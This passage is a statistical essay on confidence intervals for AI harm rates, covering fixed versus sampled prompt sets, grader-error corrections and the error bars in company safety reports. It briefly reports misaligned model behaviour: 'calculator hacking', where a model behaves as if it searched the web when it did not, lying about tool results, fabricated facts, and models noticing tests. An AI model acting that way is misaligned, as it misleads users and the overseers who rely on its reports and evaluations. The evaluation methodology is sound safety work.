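The finite population correction returns if the list is itself a random sample from a larger bank of M prompts and the estimand is the bank's average harm probability. The variance is then

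(1 − J/M) V_b/J + V_w/(J × T)

With 100 prompts from a bank of 400, the standard error in the example is 1.4 points. The correction applies only to the between-prompt part, because the model's responses would remain random even if the evaluator ran the whole bank.

### Miller's superpopulation of questions

The current discussion of this choice in AI evaluation largely starts with *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written when few evaluations of language models reported any uncertainty. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed treating the questions in a test as random draws from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population of questions." This applies Fisher's idea of a hypothetical infinite population to test questions. It lets an evaluator draw conclusions about the skill a test is meant to measure rather than about the particular questions in it.

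Miller splits the variance into the same two parts and recommends reporting a standard error beside every score. If the model answers each question several times, the evaluator should average the answers to each question and calculate the standard error from those averages. In the example, the standard deviation of the 100 prompt-level rates is about 15.8 points, and dividing by √100 gives the correct standard error for the wider class, 1.6 points.

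Many tests also contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for these groups, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a mathematics test with each question in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On another reading test, it hardly changed.

Harm tests often have groups too, since they may include several wordings of one request. Suppose the 100 prompts are 20 requests with five wordings each, and the 10 vulnerable prompts all come from two requests. The standard error for a wider class of requests is then 3.4 points instead of 1.6, because the test covers only 20 requests. The standard error for the fixed list is still 0.5 points.

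Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, can remove the within-prompt variance. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the new setting. In an example with true-or-false questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to zero triples the between-question variance, because every probability becomes 0 or 1. A harm test could also give a misleading rate, because a prompt that leads to harm 1% of the time at the normal temperature might never do so at zero.

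### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepts both readings in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026). The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

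NIST's *New Report*, the agency's own summary, describes three ways to estimate accuracy:

- The simple average is the share of correct answers. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions.
- The "regression-free" method averages the scores from several trials of each question and uses a different standard error for each kind of accuracy.
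- A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) is a regression that estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each question is. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave much wider intervals than the regression-free method. For generalized accuracy, the simple average gave valid intervals, but the regression-free method gave narrower ones by using more trials. The GLMM gave the narrowest. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

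The usual formula gives too wide an interval for a fixed benchmark because the standard deviation of the results includes the differences between questions. Ye (2026) gives an extreme case in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, its score on that benchmark has no sampling error. With 100 problems, the usual formula would still give a standard error of 5 percentage points.

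These results are about accuracy, but the same algebra applies to harm. A model that responds harmlessly 95% of the time has a 5% harm rate, and both figures have the same standard error. The usual formula therefore also tends to give intervals that are too wide for a fixed list of harm prompts, by an amount that depends on the prompts. If no prompt has a harm probability above 1%, for instance, the differences between those probabilities add at most about 1% to the variance of a test with one response per prompt, so the usual formula is nearly right whether the prompts are treated as a fixed list or a sample.

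The GLMM's advantage is less certain to carry over. GLMMs usually assume that difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale. In our example, 90 prompts never lead to harm and 10 do so half the time, which is nothing like a bell curve. NIST says GLMMs rely on more assumptions than the other methods but also provide some ways to check them. Those checks will be weak when there are few incidents. *HiBayES*, a related framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses Bayesian models with several levels, such as responses within questions and questions within topics. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Its assumptions about the distribution of harm probabilities would likewise matter most when there are few incidents.

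Splitting the variance is useful even without an interval. NIST describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent on each question in the task about simple tables than in the one about logical arguments, but they varied more between questions. A harm rate of 5% across 100 prompts could likewise come from 10 prompts with a harm probability of 0.5 and 90 with a probability of zero, or from all 100 having a probability of 0.05. In the first case the company can study what the 10 prompts have in common, while in the second there is no group of bad prompts to find.

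### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Researchers disagree about how often the fixed list is the right target. Ye recommends it for reporting results on a published benchmark and for comparing two models on the same problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks it is rarely enough. Wang's reason is that most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability, so their uncertainty should include the choice of questions. Wang's exceptions are cases where only the specific questions matter, such as a driving test with published questions or a set of important open problems.

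Suppose a new version of the model fixes two of the 10 vulnerable prompts and is otherwise unchanged, so its harm rate on the list falls from 5% to 4%. With 100 responses per prompt from each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 points for the fixed list, so the company can be confident that the new version is safer on these prompts. The standard error is 0.7 points for the wider class, which still overstates the evidence because only two prompts changed. If improvements and deteriorations were equally likely, both changes would be improvements a quarter of the time.

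The fixed list is therefore the right target if the company wants to confirm that it has corrected known failures. If it wants to claim that the new version is safer in general, Wang is right that it has to allow for the choice of prompts.

Using the same prompts for both versions still helps with the general claim. Two separate lists of 100 prompts would give a standard error of about 2 points, because one list might contain more vulnerable prompts. Repeated responses are also more useful for a comparison than for a single rate. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more to the uncertainty of a difference than the choice of questions did, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions.

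### Prompts that nobody sampled

The standard error for a wider class of prompts assumes that someone drew the test prompts from that class at random. But people who write adversarial prompts look for wordings that make a model fail, and they may discard those that don't. Suppose a team wrote 1,000 prompts, found that only 10 ever led to harm, in half of their runs on average, and published those 10 with 90 of the others. The harm rate is 5% on the published list but 0.5% among all the prompts the team wrote, and nobody could calculate the lower rate from the 100 published prompts alone. Neyman had a similar objection to the Italian census districts that Gini and Galvani picked by hand.

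Tests with no adversarial selection can have this problem too. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 most recent public problems from a programming website and later dropped one. They acknowledge that these are all the public problems from one period, and that treating them as a random sample is an idealisation.

One reply is to define the population before writing the prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, propose doing this with a threat model, a description of the attacks that a test is meant to represent. Their threat model includes a probability distribution over harmful requests, the conditions under which the attacker works and a definition of success. The harm rate in the test then estimates the probability that an attack drawn from this distribution succeeds.

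This gives the generalized rate a meaning, but it doesn't make an existing list a random sample from the distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published set of 160 prompts, with 10 for each of 16 categories of prohibited use. They judge that complying would clearly break the relevant company's policy for only one of the 10 prompts about political activities, and that seven are borderline and two are clearly acceptable. Widening the confidence interval can't correct for prompts that don't belong in the test.

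The equal numbers of prompts per category are another problem. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 80% in one of the 16 categories and zero in the rest. Its rate on the list is 5%. But if that category makes up only 1% of the attacks in the threat model, the rate the test should estimate is 0.8%. An evaluator who knows the categories' true shares can reweight the results, though this doesn't help if the prompts within a category are unrepresentative.

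In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that a harm rate in a test also depends on how the evaluator tries to elicit harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling procedure. Kaur lists three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a test: the test must be large enough, its prompts must be distributed like those in deployment, and good performance must extend beyond the specific prompts tested. A standard error addresses only the first condition.

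An evaluator can also make the test prompts a real random sample by having a language model write thousands of prompts from fixed instructions and testing a random subset. The standard error is then justified for the wider class of prompts those instructions produce, but these may differ a lot from what attackers write. Drawing prompts from real conversations gives a more relevant population, at least for ordinary use.

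The objection is correct for a hand-picked list, where the 1.6 points can't serve as a margin for real-world harm. The 0.5-point margin for the fixed list requires no assumption about where the prompts came from. The 1.6 points can still show how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. For example, leaving out two of the 10 vulnerable prompts would have lowered the rate from 5% to 4.1%.

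### The harm probability of a single prompt

An evaluator can also estimate the probability that a single prompt leads to a harmful output. Only the model's output is random in this case, and the evaluator can sample as many outputs as the budget allows.

Ten responses give little information about a single prompt. If none of them is harmful, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the prompt's harm probability is still 26%. Together, the 90 harmless prompts in our example produced 900 responses without an incident, which puts the upper limit on their average harm probability at 0.33%. But a few of these prompts could still have much higher probabilities.

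For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had five fairly small open-weight models each generate 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. When they took one response per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Even a request with a harm probability of 1 in 10,000 should lead to about 100 incidents if users send it a million times.

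The 74% is the share of requests with at least one incident, which differs from the share of responses that are harmful. In our test of 100 prompts, counting a prompt as a failure if any of its 10 responses is harmful would raise the rate from 5% to about 10% with no change in the data. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one attack method had a single response per request and another had 392. With 392 responses, even a request with a 1% chance of harm per response has a 98% chance of at least one harmful response.

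Estimating small probabilities by brute force takes many responses. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful responses more often, and weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It uses the same principle as Pinterest's oversampling of risky posts.

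In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) also study one fixed prompt at a time. They begin with the Clopper–Pearson interval, but its lower limit is zero whenever the sample contains no incidents. They instead search for harmful responses and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total can't exceed the true harm probability, which also includes any harmful responses that the search missed. If the grader is right about the responses found, this lower bound is certain and needs no confidence level.

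Even a precise estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and found that rewording could change the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion for the original to 1.5 in 1,000 for the most harmful rewording.

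Predicting the risk from unseen prompts therefore again requires a distribution of prompts. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest harm probabilities among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but almost every request had rewordings in both parts. The result is therefore evidence that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, but it doesn't show whether the method can predict the risk from new kinds of request.

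## Is a count still uncertain when an automated grader checks every conversation?

If the grader makes mistakes, a company that grades every conversation knows the exact number of flags but still has to estimate K, the number of true incidents. So far we have assumed a perfect grader, so 200 flags meant 200 incidents. With a realistic grader, 200 flags could correspond to about 111 incidents, with a standard error of about 37. This uncertainty remains even if the company only wants to know what happened that month.

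### From flags to incidents

A grader can flag a harmless conversation or miss an incident. Let a be its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that it flags, and let s be its sensitivity, the share of incidents that it flags. The share of all conversations with a flag, g, is then

g = s × K/N + a × (1 − K/N)

Solving for K/N gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

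K/N = (g − a)/(s − a)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with a confidence interval, when a language model does the grading.

In the example, g is 0.02%. If the false-positive rate is 0.01% and the sensitivity is 90%, the corrected rate is 0.0001/0.8999, or about 11 per 100,000. That is 111 incidents, of which the grader flagged 100 and missed 11. The other 100 flags, half of the total, are false. The grader correctly classifies 99.99% of harmless conversations, but there are about 9,000 of those for every incident.

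The company has to estimate both error rates from conversations whose correct labels it knows. Suppose people check 100,000 harmless conversations and find that the grader flagged 10 of them. A count of 10 has a standard error of about 3.2, so the false-positive rate has a standard error of about 3.2 per 100,000. Dividing by s − a gives 3.5 per 100,000 for the corrected rate. With perfect labels, the standard error after full grading was zero for K/N and 1.4 per 100,000 for p.

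The exact Poisson limits for 10 errors are 4.8 and 18.4. Putting them into the formula gives a range of 18 to 169 incidents in the month, even if we treat the sensitivity as known. Uncertainty about the sensitivity matters much less. If the grader caught 90 of 100 known incidents, this uncertainty adds a standard error of about 0.4 per 100,000.

### Fixed incidents, random flags

Some uncertainty can remain even if the company knows both error rates exactly. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors*, study a population with a fixed number of true cases and a test that makes random mistakes. Repeating the test on everyone would give a different number of positives. In the notation used here, the variance of the number of flags after full grading is

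Var(flags, K fixed) = K × s(1 − s) + (N − K) × a(1 − a)

In the example this variance is 10 + 100 = 110, so the number of flags has a standard deviation of 10.5. Dividing by 0.9 gives 11.7 incidents, which makes the standard error for K/N 1.2 per 100,000. The standard error for p is 1.6 per 100,000, because the number of incidents could also have been different. Adding the uncertainty about the false-positive rate raises the standard errors to 3.7 for K/N and 3.8 for p, so the choice between K/N and p then makes almost no difference to the interval.

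If the company grades only a sample, applying the usual finite population correction to the flags makes the interval too narrow, because the correction treats the number of flags in the population as fixed. Ge and colleagues add the term above (divided by N²) to the corrected variance of the flag rate. One of their simulations tests 100 people from a population of 120. A fifth of the people have the disease, and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 15%. Their formula gives a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 using the usual correction and 6.9 using no correction.

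This analysis assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent. If the grader regularly flags a popular type of harmless request, the number of false flags will depend on how many people happen to make that request, and can vary much more than the formula implies.

### When Pinterest corrects its rates

Dobi and colleagues analyse how labelling errors affect Pinterest's estimates of how often people see content that violates its policies. For a rare violation with true rate θ, the relative error in the measured rate is approximately

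a/θ − (1 − s + a)

The second part can't be much larger than 1, since a grader can miss at most all of the violations. The first part has no such limit and grows as violations become rarer. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90% make the measured rate 90% too high. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to minimise false positives, as long as sensitivity stays acceptable.

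Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. In our example, the false-positive rate is half the measured rate, so the company should clearly apply the correction.

The threshold makes sense because the correction adds noise. Suppose the grader had wrongly flagged only 1 of the 100,000 harmless conversations. The corrected rate would be 21.1 per 100,000 instead of 20, but the standard error from the false-positive rate would also be 1.1, as large as the correction itself.

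Pinterest mostly checks negatives, because it needs many of them to estimate a very low false-positive rate. It selects the items it checks with the same random sampling procedure it uses for the daily estimate. A test set assembled for convenience could give the wrong error rates if, for example, the grader does worse on widely viewed posts. Because false positives push rare rates upwards, Pinterest relabels the same sample after a sudden increase and sends the most influential positives to experts before accepting the change.

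### When the correction fails

With too few checks, the corrected rate can be meaningless. If the company had checked only 10,000 harmless conversations, it would expect one false flag. About 37% of the time it would find none and subtract nothing. About 26% of the time it would find two or more, and the corrected rate would be zero or negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which audits whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue, estimated one error rate for a film dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero.

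The correction also fails when the grader misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for AI agents that handle transactions, includes a case where the judge flagged nothing, so the formula had no signal to correct. It concludes more generally that a near-zero flag rate from a judge with low sensitivity provides almost no information about the true rate.

Comparing two models is even riskier if the company measures the grader's error rates on one model and reuses them for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any mismatch between the grader's error rates on the two models produces a bias proportional to 1/(s − a). In a test with biology questions, reusing the error rates gave a confidently negative difference between two models when the true difference was positive.

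Fiedler recommends checking that s − a is large and similar for both models, but this check isn't enough for rare harms. Our grader has an s − a of almost 0.9, which looks excellent, yet half of its flags are false. Suppose a new version of the model has the same true rate but a writing style that raises the false-positive rate from 10 to 12 per 100,000. s − a would change by only 0.00002, but the company would see 22 flags per 100,000 and conclude that harm had risen by 20%.

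### Combining flags with human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines grader labels for all N conversations with human labels for a random sample of n. Let y be the human label and ŷ the grader's. The estimate is

estimated K/N = (average of ŷ over all N) + (average of y − ŷ over the n)

The second average estimates the grader's average error and corrects for it, without a separate sensitivity or false-positive rate. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. They usually use it to estimate K/N, whereas machine-learning researchers usually use it to estimate p, but the point estimate is the same.

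If S_e² is the variance of y − ŷ over the month and S² is the variance of the true labels, the variances are

- (1 − f) S_e²/n for K/N
- (1 − f) S_e²/n + S²/N for p.

Mozer gives the first formula for the survey version. The second adds the month's own variation, as Wu and colleagues do. In both, n counts only the conversations with human labels, so f is the share that people have checked. Automatically grading every conversation doesn't make f equal 1. The variance for K/N is therefore zero only if every conversation has a human label or the grader's errors are all the same.

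The method helps only if the grader is accurate enough. Our grader makes 111 mistakes (100 false flags and 11 misses), and the month has 111 incidents. S_e² is therefore about the same as S², and the company would do just as well with the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's labels by a weight. The best weight here is 0.5, which reduces the variance of the difference by 45%.

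The table shows the resulting standard errors per 100,000.

| Conversations with human labels | Standard error for K/N | Standard error for p |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 100,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 200,000 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 500,000 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1.1 |

Mozer considers the difference between the estimands negligible in typical applications, which have hundreds of human labels and many thousands of units. The first row is consistent with this, though a standard error of 7.8 is nearly as large as the rate.

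Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. If humans label 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, their formulas give p a standard error of 4.0 per 100,000 with Rogan–Gladen and 2.6 with PPI++. The human labels alone would give 3.3.

The finite version is often the natural choice for fixed test sets. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) uses it to test whether language models answer election questions differently when users mention their race or party. People rated 40 of the 186 pairs of answers in each comparison, so the finite population correction narrows the interval by about 11%. In simulations with so few labels, choosing the weight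 from the data made the intervals too narrow, so Emmenegger and colleagues fixed it at 1 for the human ratings.

When incidents are this rare, human reviewers are better used checking all 200 flags and a random 100,000 of the unflagged conversations than checking a random sample of all conversations. Suppose they confirm 100 flags and find one missed incident. That one represents about ten in the whole month, so the estimate is 110 incidents. The exact 95% limits are 101 and 153, compared with 18 and 169 in the Rogan–Gladen example, which also used 100,000 human checks. The standard errors are about 0.9 per 100,000 for K/N and 1.4 for p, so the choice of estimand matters again.

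### When even the trusted labels are noisy

Human labels contain mistakes too. In Pinterest's tests against expert labels, the majority vote of three human reviewers was noticeably more accurate than a single reviewer. Emmenegger and colleagues average five ratings for each pair of answers and assume that the remaining noise is negligible. Without that assumption, the interval shouldn't shrink to zero even when people have labelled everything.

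Sancibrián (2024), in *Estimation uncertainty in repeated finite populations*, provides a correction for this situation. Suppose the company measures n of N units T times each. If V_b is the variance of the units' true values and V_w is the variance of the measurement noise, the variance of the estimated average is

(1 − f) V_b/n + V_w/(n × T)

The formula for test prompts drawn from a bank has the same form, where the noise is the randomness in the model's responses. A conventional standard error is too large because it leaves out the factor 1 − f. The usual finite population correction ignores the noise, so it gives a standard error of zero at full coverage. With at least two measurements per unit, the analyst can estimate V_w from the disagreement within units and V_b from the remaining variance. The analyst can then subtract f × V_b/n from the conventional variance.

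For example, suppose two reviewers score the severity of all 400 incidents in a fixed set, and we average the two scores for each incident. If the true severities and the noise in these averages each have a variance of 1, the conventional standard error is 0.07 points, but the correct standard error for the set's average severity is 0.05 points.

Sancibrián applies the method to data on killings by police from 7,585 US police departments, and estimates how many people would have died if the ten largest departments had shared the Chicago department's specific characteristics. The conventional 90% interval is 545 to 700, and the corrected one is 565 to 667. The corrected interval excludes the number of deaths that actually occurred, so the predicted change is no longer ambiguous.

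The correction requires measurements that are right on average and whose errors are not too closely related. Running the same grader twice may meet neither requirement. A mistake on a harmless conversation can only be a false flag, so errors on those conversations don't average out to zero, and the grader may repeat the same mistake each time. If it flagged the same 200 conversations on every run, the estimated noise and the corrected standard error would both be zero, even if 100 of the flags were wrong. Separate human reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes, unless they all misread the definition of an incident in the same way.

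## What do harm-rate reports state now, and what should they state?

Companies that publish harm rates usually state the period and the definition of harm, but rarely the sampling fraction or what their error bars are meant to cover. Omitting the sampling fraction hardly matters on a large platform, because the company examines only a tiny share of the traffic. Grading mistakes and changes in how people use the model can matter much more.

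### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI has published unusually detailed harm rates for ChatGPT. Before a release, Williams and colleagues forecast the new model's rates with a method they call deployment simulation. They take users' conversations with the previous model, remove the last response and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader labels the replacements, and the share it flags is the forecast. For GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about tool results, and compared the forecasts with the rates in real traffic.

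The target is precisely defined as each behaviour's prevalence from day 7 to day 21 after release, which makes it a finite-population rate for two weeks that are now over. The population is the part of ChatGPT's traffic that comes from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, excluding temporary chats, enterprise customers and conversations with attached files. An incident is anything the grader flags, whether or not the flag is correct. This definition is sensible for testing forecasts because the same grader labels both the simulated and the real responses.

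Williams and colleagues sampled about n = 700,000 items from the two weeks and counted the flags, k, in each category. (They write N and K for these two numbers.) They scored each forecast p with the binomial negative log-likelihood per item:

−[k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)] / n

A lower score is better. The score is lowest when p equals k/n and rises as the observed count becomes less likely under the forecast. The score treats every item as an independent trial with the same probability of a flag. The error bars in the charts come from the same model and show one Bernoulli standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate.

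Williams and colleagues therefore apply a superpopulation formula to a finite-population target. Strictly, the standard error for those two weeks should include the factor √(1 − f), where f is the fraction sampled, but they don't disclose the total traffic, so readers can't calculate f. If the 700,000 items were 1% of the eligible traffic, the error bars would be 0.5% too wide. At 10%, they would be 5% too wide. The true fraction is probably small because ChatGPT is so widely used, and if so, the mismatch is negligible.

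The formula suits the rate in those two weeks better than it suits the model's underlying rate. If individual items are drawn by simple random sampling, the standard error for a fixed period is valid even with repeat users and unusual days, because only the selection is random. Repeat users and unusual days do matter if a reader takes the error bar as a margin of error for GPT-5.4's behaviour in general. The large variation within earlier deployments is a reason for caution, although Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during them. The GPT-5.4 window is too short for a similar check.

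They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more. This threshold assumes that their audit would find any behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 items, and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kind of misaligned behaviour.

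The weakest point is the assumption about the audit. It is supported by only one earlier behaviour, a fairly common one that the audit would have caught. For behaviours that OpenAI already tracks, its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain only one incident on average.

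### Forecast error is often larger than sampling error

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses and the observed rate was 35.2. In a sample of 700,000, the observed rate means about 246 incidents and a 95% margin of 4.4 per 100,000. The forecast is less precise. If it came from about 200,000 conversations, the number Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.2, it represents only about three incidents, with exact 95% limits of 0.3 and 4.4 per 100,000. But even the forecast's upper limit is about a seventh of the observed rate's lower limit. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 per 100,000 would have given a smaller error.

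To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own conversations. Apart from chance, any difference between the resulting rate and the real rate must come from the simulation. They also compared this result with the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolates the effect of changes in what users asked. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without its faults, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

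Calculator hacking was an extreme case. Across all forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and OpenAI describes the worst errors as roughly ten times larger. Sampling error alone could explain a typical error for the rarest behaviours but not for the more common ones. Suppose the simulation and the real traffic have the same underlying rate, and the company samples 200,000 responses from each. If that rate is 20 per 100,000, half of the forecasts would be within a factor of about 1.16 of the rate measured in real traffic. At 2 per 100,000, half would be within a factor of about 1.6.

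Sampling error also affects the observed rates treated as the truth. The observed extremism rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4, which Williams and colleagues list as a 5.6-fold increase. In 200,000 conversations, 0.8 per 100,000 is about two incidents. The exact confidence limits for two incidents are 0.1 and 3.6 per 100,000, so the real increase could have been much smaller or much larger.

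Ordinary mistakes can be larger still. Williams and colleagues entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts in their registered baseline as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With 200,000 conversations, the standard error of that rate is about 12 per 100,000, so the mistake was about 16 standard errors. After they corrected it and another error, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same (p = 0.66). The p-value comes from flipping the signs of the differences between the two methods in every possible combination of categories. The test therefore varies which method does better in each category and keeps the sampled conversations fixed.

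### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators usually can't see a company's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They took a random sample of about 100,000 conversations, had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last response in each, and compared the flag rates with those in real traffic.

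The sampling fraction here is known to be about 10%, so a finite population correction would narrow an interval for WildChat by at most 5%. But the estimand is usually the rate in current use, and no sample of WildChat, however large, includes current conversations. In the main study, WildChat forecasts missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI data.

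With a slightly larger set of models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. For a forecast of 20 per 100,000, that range is about 2 to 220, whereas a binomial interval from 100,000 conversations would be about 11 to 29. The forecasts were worst for behaviours connected with long tasks and tool use, which are rare in WildChat, but they were useful for distinguishing common failures from rare ones and for ranking models.

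Sheahan and Carroll say that a sample of this size lets them estimate rates as low as 0.001%, or one incident in 100,000. The exact 95% limits for that one incident are 0.03 and 5.6 per 100,000. They also explain that the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one incident if the rate is about 0.003%, which is a better guide to what the sample can detect.

### Error margins in system cards

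AI companies publish system cards, which are safety reports on new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compares the new model with GPT-5.5 using Fisher's exact test, which treats the total number of incidents for the two models as fixed. Two categories of disallowed content changed significantly at a threshold of 0.1, with no correction for the number of tests. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and harmful responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. With ten independent categories and no real changes, chance alone would produce up to one significant result on average, so one of the two could easily be noise.

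OpenAI also plots the ratio of each simulated rate to the real one, and shades the range where 90% of the ratios would fall if the two rates differed only by chance. For 40 incidents in each sample, the range is about 0.69 to 1.44. It depends only on the two counts, so OpenAI is again using a superpopulation formula without a correction. Most of the errors for disallowed content were consistent with chance, but several for misaligned behaviour were not. Presenting a forecast this way helps readers see which errors a larger sample might fix.

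OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models without giving a confidence interval in the text. OpenAI had both models continue the same 54,218 coding tasks from its employees. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%), a reduction of 53%. If we treat the total of 107 flags as fixed and assume the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is 29% to 70%. This interval is somewhat too wide if the same tasks tended to produce flags for both models, and too narrow if a few employees account for many of the flags.

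The evidence that Astra does better on tasks like these is therefore strong, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI cautions that internal coding tasks differ from outside use. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and such awareness may improve a model's behavior. Excluding the tasks where either model showed it changed the reduction only from 53% to about 57%.

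Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of adversarial prompts. It doesn't explain whether the intervals apply only to those prompts or to similar attacks in general. NIST makes this distinction for model accuracy.

Many reports give even less information. Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI companies show error bars at all, they usually show one standard error on each side, often without a label. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time. Only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test. Arawjo also criticises an Anthropic label, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", because it gives no confidence level. The label does indicate the estimand, though. Resampling within problems varies the responses but not the problems, so the bars are for a fixed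 list of problems.

### Rates from YouTube and Meta

Social media companies have published harm rates for longer. Google's *Transparency Report* defines YouTube's violative view rate as the share of a quarter's views that went to videos that break YouTube's rules, excluding spam. Reviewers estimate it from a sample of views. YouTube (2021) gave a range of 0.16% to 0.18%, and the NZ Herald reported a range of 0.63% to 0.72% for the last quarter of 2017. Google hired the statistician Arnold Barnett to review the method, which he called "thoroughly sensible" (quoted in Analysis Group's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, 2021).

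The target is again a finite-population rate, here for one quarter. YouTube declined to disclose how many views the violating videos had received, so readers can't convert the percentage into a number of views. If 0.16% to 0.18% is a 95% interval from a simple random sample, readers can infer that YouTube reviewed about 650,000 views, which would be a negligible share of the quarter's total.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explains its 95% intervals more clearly than most AI companies do. If it repeated the measurement 100 times "using different samples each time", it would expect the interval to contain the true number 95 times. Only the sample varies in this explanation, so the interval applies to the content people actually viewed. For very rare violations, Meta gives only an upper limit. It also warns that reviewers sometimes make mistakes, and it may have two people label the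 same item and a third settle disagreements.

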